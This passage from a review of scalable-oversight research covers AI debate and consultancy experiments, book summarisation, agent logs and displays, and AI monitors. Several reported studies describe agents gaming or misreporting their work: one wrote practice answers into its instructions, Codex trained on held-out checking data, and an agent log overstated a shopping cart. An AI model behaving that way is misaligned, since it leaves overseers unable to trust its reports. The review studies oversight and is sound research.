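The judges in the unsuccessful pairs also checked less often once they had a critic. They tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing the claims. Developers who started with ChatGPT's code review seem to have done something similar, searching less of the code themselves. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate requires both a better-informed critic and a judge who checks what the critic writes. But the same two pairs lacked both, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few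 to establish a general rule.

Where debate helped, judges' rate of accepting incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they did not reject many more correct ones. The whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and removing all later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In this design, the critic sees the solution before writing, so its opening statement is already a reply. In effect, the judge receives one independent critique, and a longer argument does not improve the verdict.

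Adding a second model does not by itself explain the benefit. On programming problems, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones. Judges did not improve significantly in either pair tested, and the weakest judge did worse. Both consultants defended a solution, but neither was assigned to look for faults.

It is less clear whether people would respond the same way, because nearly all the evidence from experiments without a hidden text comes from AI judges. An exception is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), in which people became more accurate after debates about unfamiliar scientific topics but not after assigned consultancy.

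## Does debate correct judges who start with the wrong belief?

Judges in the reading experiments had never seen the story, so they had few opinions about it. Judges often do have a view on a question about vaccines or nuclear fusion before the debate begins. In two studies that recorded these views first, people were more accurate after debates than before them. Debate corrected about the same share of mistaken judges as a single assigned adviser did, but it led far fewer people to abandon a correct answer.

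### Why starting beliefs matter

As in the hotel-review experiment, asking people before and after the help separates the effect of the help from what they already knew, but only if the experimenter counts changes in each direction. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start out right. If the debate misleads 15 of those 60 and corrects 15 of the other 40, accuracy stays at 60% even though 30 people changed their answers.

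Confirmation bias could make debate useless or even harmful if judges side with the debater who agrees with them. Judges may also start with a belief about the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people hired to evaluate a model may assume it is very capable, and may therefore expect it to be trustworthy on the task they are checking.

A true general belief can also lead to a wrong answer on a particular question. Someone who rightly thinks that masks protect against COVID-19 may still struggle to judge the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

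### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges had to say whether claims about the disease were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

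Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o took part, one arguing for "true" and the other for "false". In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The AI systems could cite both reliable and misleading sources, while the judges saw only the arguments.

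| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Each format produced 448 judgements. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. After the exchange, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while the 4.7-point difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on belief was not significant either (*p* = 0.13), so these results do not show that debate suits mainstream judges better.

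The two groups also started out almost equally accurate. General scepticism about the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether a person would misjudge a particular claim, so comparing the groups is only a weak test of whether debate corrects mistaken people.

Debate improved calibration as well. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, on which lower is better and a judge who always states 50% confidence gets 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, which is considerably worse than if they had always stated 50%.

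An appendix to the paper describes a serious flaw in the comparison between the formats. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy may therefore partly reflect the selection of better judges and their practice at the task. The judges' seven-point improvement during debates doesn't depend on this comparison.

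As in the reading experiments, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions with an honest consultant and 37% with a dishonest one. If judges kept responding the same way and the consultant argued for the truth in 70% of sessions, they would be right about 70% of the time (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%), which would match debate.

### Unfamiliar scientific topics

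Carro and colleagues, whose paper NeurIPS accepted in 2026, chose subjects on which people would have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exoplanets, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In each pair, the false statement followed naturally from a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should find it plausible that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic travel in the 1970s. The true statement was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market.

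Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o, played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and had to argue consistently from the general belief behind its statement. In the debate about aircraft, one side pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which would seem like a good argument to anyone who already accepts the false belief.

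The study had 507 participants across five experiments. In the two that compared the formats most directly, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant.

| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Everyone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

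The overall gain with debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the change with consultancy was not. People who started with a false general belief improved most after a debate, although they were still wrong more often than right. They also had the most room to improve, and the changes within each belief group were not significant on their own.

Average confidence rose in both formats, from 58% to 68% with debate and from 57% to 73% with consultancy. The rise was larger with consultancy, even though consultancy didn't improve accuracy. After debates, however, highly confident judgements were more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the main debate group with people from a later discussion experiment and found that 61.3% of all judgements were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of judgements met that threshold.

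Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a person convinced that Concorde carried passengers might then work out that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight. The 89 participants were right 58.4% of the time on the new question, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

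### How solid is the improvement?

Unlike the consultancy group, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because it had a larger share of people with false general beliefs. Starting low made improvement easier, since random answers the second time would have raised accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The debate group's final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing.

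However, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched to the wrong one. A difference that large would be unlikely if switching were unrelated to whether the first answer was right.

In the same paper, two more groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people in the other, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. In total, 58 people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 did the reverse. Chance would very rarely produce such an imbalance (*p* < 0.001 in a standard paired test). The benefit therefore looks real, but ten points is a better estimate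 of its size than sixteen.

It is less certain that debate beat consultancy overall. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this for people, and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Based on the published counts, the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.25). The difference between the two groups' improvements is nominally significant (*p* ≈ 0.03), but *p* rises to about 0.1 when all three debate groups are included.

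The formats differ much more clearly in which judges changed their minds. The counts below follow from the percentages in the two papers.

| | Started wrong, ended right | Started right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
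| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected mistaken judges at least as often as debate did, but it misled initially correct judges two to three times as often. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy experiment, people were about equally likely to abandon a right answer and a wrong one.

The sessions in which a consultant opposed the judge's first answer suggest why. In the COVID-19 study, 75% of mistaken judges changed their answer when an honest consultant argued against it, and 51% of correct judges changed theirs when a dishonest consultant did the same. Judges had some ability to recognise the truth, but in these sessions they heard only the case against their first answer, whereas in a debate someone also defended it.

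This explanation fits both studies, but neither tests it separately from other explanations. Rahman and colleagues selected their debate judges, and Carro and colleagues paid people an average of £16.93 an hour for the main debate task and £11.48 for consultancy. In the second study, the researchers also took the true statements from specialist sources and wrote the false ones themselves, without asking experts to verify them. A stronger test would randomly assign people from one pool to the two formats, with the same pay, and include a consultant that chooses its own side.

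### Votes and discussions

Several judges may be better than one, provided they don't all make the same mistake. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 artificial groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority vote was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest score for people in the study. After the debate, the weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than the simple majority.

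If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, then

chance that the majority is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time at *p* = 0.60 but 42.5% at *p* = 0.45. Voting exaggerates the judges' existing tendency, so a debate that moves people from just below 50% to above it looks more powerful when their votes are combined. Individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, while group decisions improved by 19. Voting does not correct a misconception that most of the group shares. Groups in which most members held the false general belief were right only 44.4% of the time after weighted voting, compared with 86.1% for the others.

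Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked online for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by five points.

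The short discussions and small groups may partly explain the lack of a benefit. Still, someone who saw only the confidence ratings would think talking had helped. Collecting independent votes is also cheaper than bringing judges together.

### Can AI judges stand in for people?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues tried to make AI judges more realistic by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges. After debates, these persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. People scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%.

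Personas made the judges more accurate, but there is little sign that they made them better at imitating people. After debates, persona-based judges gave the same answer as the person they were imitating 66.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from coin flips, but two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people slightly more often, 67.9% of the time, even though it was less accurate and would be expected to agree only 58% of the time by the same calculation.

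Telling debaters about the judge could also change which side they want to defend, though assigning positions hides this effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer defending the position that suited the judge's persona over the one they had previously favoured. If debaters could choose sides, both might want to defend what the judge already believed.

Carro and colleagues found no consistent effect of debate on AI judges. Judges with no assigned belief already answered 79.6% of the questions correctly on average, because the facts were probably in their training data. The researchers created mistaken judges by instructing models to hold a false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

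| Judge | No assigned belief | False general belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |
| People (main debate group) | Not applicable | 20.0% → 44.4% |

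Among judges with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with debate, and Gemma-3-4b, a small open model from Google, got significantly worse. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a false belief, debate made it even less accurate. An experimenter who tested only one AI judge could have concluded that debate helps, has no effect or does harm, depending on the model and its instructions.

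The assigned beliefs are also a poor substitute for real ones. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to respond authentically from the false belief and not to use their general knowledge, but allowed them to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions. Unlike a person who kept a false belief, a model that did so may have been following its instructions rather than making a mistake.

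The order of the arguments also affected some AI judges. With no assigned belief, Gemma-3-4b was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, showed a similar gap, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that judges favoured the second speaker instead when debaters took turns. Researchers who present every debate in only one order could mistake this bias for an effect of the arguments.

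AI judges with an assigned false belief were usually less confident when they gave the right answer than when they gave the wrong one, so weighting their votes by confidence would favour wrong answers. When people were highly confident after a debate, their answers were more likely to be right.

Discussion could also make AI judges worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because groups with a correct majority gave up the right answer. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups of seven judges with different models and personas. But diversity doesn't always help. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models of differing ability often abandoned correct answers after reading one another's reasoning, even when the stronger models were in the majority.

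Differences in ability may explain some of the variation between AI judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, argue that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of capability. That could explain why the smallest models did badly, but GPT-5.2 was the only judge that improved significantly without an assigned belief, and it was also one of the judges that debate harmed when they were assigned a false belief. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, which would apply to most of their human judges but few of their AI judges.

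AI judges are the right judges to test if an AI will do the judging in practice. If people will judge, experiments with AI judges can help researchers choose which designs to try, but they can't establish whether people will benefit. A debating method that works on a model that doesn't favor the first or most familiar argument may still fail on a person who does.

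## Do summaries and activity logs help people check long pieces of work?

In the experiments on critiques and debate, judges usually assessed a short answer, even if the text behind it was long. Some AI work is too long for a judge to go through, or depends on a source that is too long. Checking the summary of a novel can mean reading the novel, and an AI agent may work for hours before it reports a result. Summaries and activity logs can save much of this time. In the few studies with people, better displays have made checking faster but have not clearly helped people catch more errors.

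### Judging a book through summaries of its parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise whole books. The model could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once, while the books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages for the model to summarise. The model then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated the process until a single summary covered the book, which usually took four rounds.

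People provided the training data by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries by the model. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's own summaries. The researchers asked them to judge each new summary only against those summaries, not against the part of the book they covered.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes chapter summaries as a way to help people evaluate a summary of a book without reading the book. This saved a lot of time, because people took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks that the work was split into.

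For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it out of 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones.

Judgements made from summaries of a book's parts were good enough to train a model that sometimes summarised a whole book well. But Wu and colleagues did not measure how accurate those judgements were, or how much judges miss when they haven't read the book. That would have required two groups to rate the same book summaries, one that had read the book and one that had read only the summaries of its parts. All the final ratings came from people who had read the book.

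### How an omission reaches the judge unseen

If the model leaves an important event out of its summary of a passage, the event is also missing from every summary built on that one. A judge who compares the final summary with the summaries just below it can't detect the omission, because the event is missing from both levels.

Suppose that each of the four rounds keeps an important detail 90% of the time. The final summary then contains 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the important details, so 34% are missing. The judge compares it with text that has already been through three rounds and contains 0.9³, or 73%, of them. The judge can therefore notice the 7% lost in the last round but not the 27% lost earlier, which is about four in five of the missing details. People also judge a sample of the lower-level summaries, but those judgements train the model and don't correct this book summary.

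False statements can spread in the same way. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge one level up would have had no reason to doubt it.

A summary may leave out something important because it seemed minor at the time. The importance of a detail in a mystery may become clear only at the end. Signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a major theme of the book.

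Wu and colleagues found that readers rated full-book summaries lower than other judges had rated the summaries in any of the smaller tasks, and the researchers attribute this to errors building up. They also had another model answer questions about books and films using only the summaries. Its answers scored 18.5 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers when it had only the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the summaries from one level below. A different system that searched the original text scored 32.0, though differences between the systems may explain part of that gap.

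Judges also agreed with one another less often when they found the summaries they were working from less coherent. Wu and colleagues considered letting judges consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, as judges in the 2022 critique experiment could consult the source text. They decided against it partly because their models could not take in enough text. Access to the book would help with contradictions, but judges would have no reason to check it if a summary was coherent but left out an event.

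### Logs of an agent's actions

AI agents usually leave a log of their plans, commands and stated reasons, sometimes with screenshots. A full log can be too long to read, while a shortened one can leave out the step that went wrong. The agent also writes much of the log, so the log can be wrong about what happened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used an agent from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that can operate a web browser. In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its work through the standard log, which listed each step and included summaries and screenshots.

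The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find a youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent added two items to the cart but the log showed three, and the participant believed the log.

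### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots, like the evidence in a fact-checking aid. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium task, one requirement might be that the prices cover two adults and two children, and one assumption might be that the family does not live in Washington State.

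Participants judged finished tasks and could still open the full log. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct judgements when the agent was right | 11 of 12 (92%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
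| Average time per task | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but each display was tested on different tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People also spent longer on tasks with the specification and opened the full log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display, so the extra checking may have mattered more than the display itself.

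Participants' explanations suggest one reason the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price or overlook part of a page, and a flowchart shows the plan much more clearly than the mistake. The specification, a list of requirements, directs attention to the result, but some people found it hard to relate to what the agent had done.

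### Faster checking and more confident mistakes

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the judge to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four tasks with this interface and four with the original log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web.

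| | Original log | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | Not reported |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | Not reported |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

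Counts calculated from the published averages show that people caught the same number of errors with the new interface as with the original log. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People caught errors faster with the new interface, but the average time across all tasks fell by only 12 seconds. They were also more confident in their judgement when they wrongly accepted the agent's answer.

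Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. When people caught an error, the average time fell by 41 seconds, and individual times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Dividing the two gives about 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means people were faster with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

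Even the large effects are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, or roughly from 12 percentage points worse to 22 points better. The interval for confidence in missed errors, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. That comparison uses 11 judgements with each display and treats them as independent, even though some came from the same person.

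If 12 people try both displays, a standard test has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect size is about 0.9 or more, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. It does give a reason to distrust people's own impression that a display has helped them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks in the new interface may have contributed to participants' false confidence. The researchers filled in the specification from the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a tick beside it. They also note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. People who don't make that effort in everyday use might depend more on the ticks.

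### Defects that pass the tests

A passing test can reassure a judge much as a green tick does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

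People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they missed it or failed to fix it but still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when the defect remained as when they had fixed it.

Most people did try to check the code. The researchers followed how far they got in each task:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the supplied checks | 65 |
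| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. They most often missed defects because they ran checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five tasks, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it.

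A longer log would probably not have helped the people whose checks were too general, because they already had the code and could run any test. They needed to know which requirement to test. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

After three tasks, people learned how well their solutions had worked. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks revealed the defect, and they were better at recognising it, but they did not check more often. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement in fixing defects.

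A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since people fixed 75% of them in one task and 8% in another. The study shows where checking fails but not which kind of assistance would improve it, because nobody reviewed the same code with a different kind. The agent's code was wrong at first in four of every six tasks. If people pay less attention when errors are rare, they may miss more silent defects in ordinary work.

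### How developers check agents in practice

Professional developers say they rely on similar signals. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used software agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent work, partly because they tended to give it small tasks. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards.

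To save time, the developers often assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also skimmed the agent's explanations for signs of trouble, and tended to trust it when they did not know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

These shortcuts are reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Some developers were much stricter with important code, and one read and approved every line. The interviews didn't measure how many errors anyone missed, but the experiments show that two of the shortcuts can fail, because a sensible plan can lead to a wrong answer and defective code can pass its tests.

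Attention may also fade during a long task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in their assistant's output. It also cites a comparison of methods for overseeing agents that use computers. In that comparison, the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

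### Understanding a log and finding an error

A clear display can help people find out what an agent did. In *AgentGUI* (2026), Zhao, Sohn and colleagues tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and files, and shows how long each stage took. Eight people used it to answer questions about one agent run, and used an existing dashboard to answer questions about another. They averaged 93% accuracy with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (*p* = 0.031), and took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the dashboard. Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average accuracy would have been about 84%.

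The quiz questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time, what files it had produced and which commands it had run. People could also tell from the questions where to look, so the quiz tested whether they could find a fact when asked for it. To find an error, a judge has to work out which facts matter and then recognise that something is wrong.

In one of the study's runs, the researchers asked an agent to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. The agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into those instructions, which broke the rules of the task. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the test questions. Someone could correctly report how long the agent had worked and which files it had changed without realising it had cheated. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether people would notice such a problem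 by themselves.

Displays can highlight some errors automatically. In an example from *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user reviewing an agent's work found three errors that the interface had marked in red, including a command with too many arguments. This helps users find failures that software can detect, but not defects that produce no error message.

### Letting an AI choose what to show

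An AI monitor could instead read the whole log and pick out the decisions that a person should check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models in this role on 300 software examples. People reviewed the reference answers, but no human judges used the monitors' findings in the main experiments, so the results measure the monitors' performance, not whether they improve people's judgment.

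In 100 of the examples, the log came from a real session in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what had happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. With the original log, the eight models cited at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. When a program first grouped related requests, actions and results, the range rose to 37% to 61%. Even the best monitors cited none of the correct evidence in about four cases out of ten. Like someone judging a book summary, a person who read only the monitors' findings would have no sign of what was missing.

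Locating a problem more accurately did not always help a monitor explain it. In another 100 examples, researchers had changed how a program behaved without making its existing tests fail. With the grouped evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, improved from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1 at locating the changed code, but its score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to OpenAI's Codex coding agent in five case studies. In one, Codex trained a model on data reserved for checking it, which made the model look better than it was. Codex disclosed this only when it used the method. In another, it asked the user whether to prioritise accuracy or recall, which the plan had left open. These cases show that a monitor can bring a hidden decision to a person's attention, but they don't show how often people would then judge it correctly.

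## When does adding a person improve on the AI alone?

In most experiments so far, an AI helped a person who made the final judgement. The result can be more accurate than the AI alone only if the person is right on some items that the AI gets wrong and there is a way to identify those items. People usually are right on some of them, but researchers have had little success in identifying which ones.

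### The items only the person gets right

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions that tested specialist knowledge, factual research, reading of long documents and detection of deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. Three to five people recruited online also answered each question without the study's assistance, although they could search the web and consult other AI tools. The researchers took the most common AI answer and the most common human answer to each question. They dropped 300 questions because the AI got nearly all of them right, used 40% of the rest to tune their methods, and tested them on the remaining 952.

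| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 390 (41.0%) | 266 (27.9%) | 656 (68.9%) |
| AI wrong | 85 (8.9%) | 211 (22.2%) | 296 (31.1%) |
| Total | 475 (49.9%) | 477 (50.1%) | 952 |

A method that always chose the right answer when either the AI or the people had it would score 77.8%, which is the AI's 68.9% plus the 8.9% of questions that only the people got right. Shi and colleagues show that, in general, choosing between two sets of answers can improve on the better set by at most the share of items answered correctly only in the worse set.

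A real method will also make some bad swaps. Suppose it uses the people's answer on a share *s* of the questions that only they got right, and on a share *f* of the questions that only the AI got right. Then, in percentage points,

change from the AI's accuracy = 8.9*s* − 27.9*f*

Swaps on the other questions make no difference, because both answers are right or both are wrong. Swapping helps overall only if *s* is more than three times *f*.

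People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, partly because both tended to miss the same ones. People were right on 59% of the questions the AI answered correctly but only 29% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, that 8.9% share would have been about 15.5%.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows mathematically that a person and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone, even if both do worse on the same kind of case, as long as their relative strengths differ enough from one kind to another. Suppose half of all cases are hard. The AI is right on 95% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, while the person is right on 80% and 60%. The AI alone scores 67.5% and the person alone 70%, but sending only the hard cases to the person gives 77.5%.

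Another theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), finds that a person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if the AI's ability falls within a certain range. That range narrows as the person's and the AI's information overlap more. When the overlap is large, people misuse a weak AI's advice so much that they do worse with it than without it, while a strong AI does better alone.

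### Better than the person, but not better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and people working with the AI. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, where a positive value means people with AI did better than the baseline.

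| Baseline | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decisions only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creative tasks only | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

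AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Judging whether an AI output is correct is a decision, so it belongs to the group of tasks where combining people and AI led to losses on average.

In more than 95% of the cases, the person made the final decision after seeing what the AI produced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the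 AI alone. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better than its judges.

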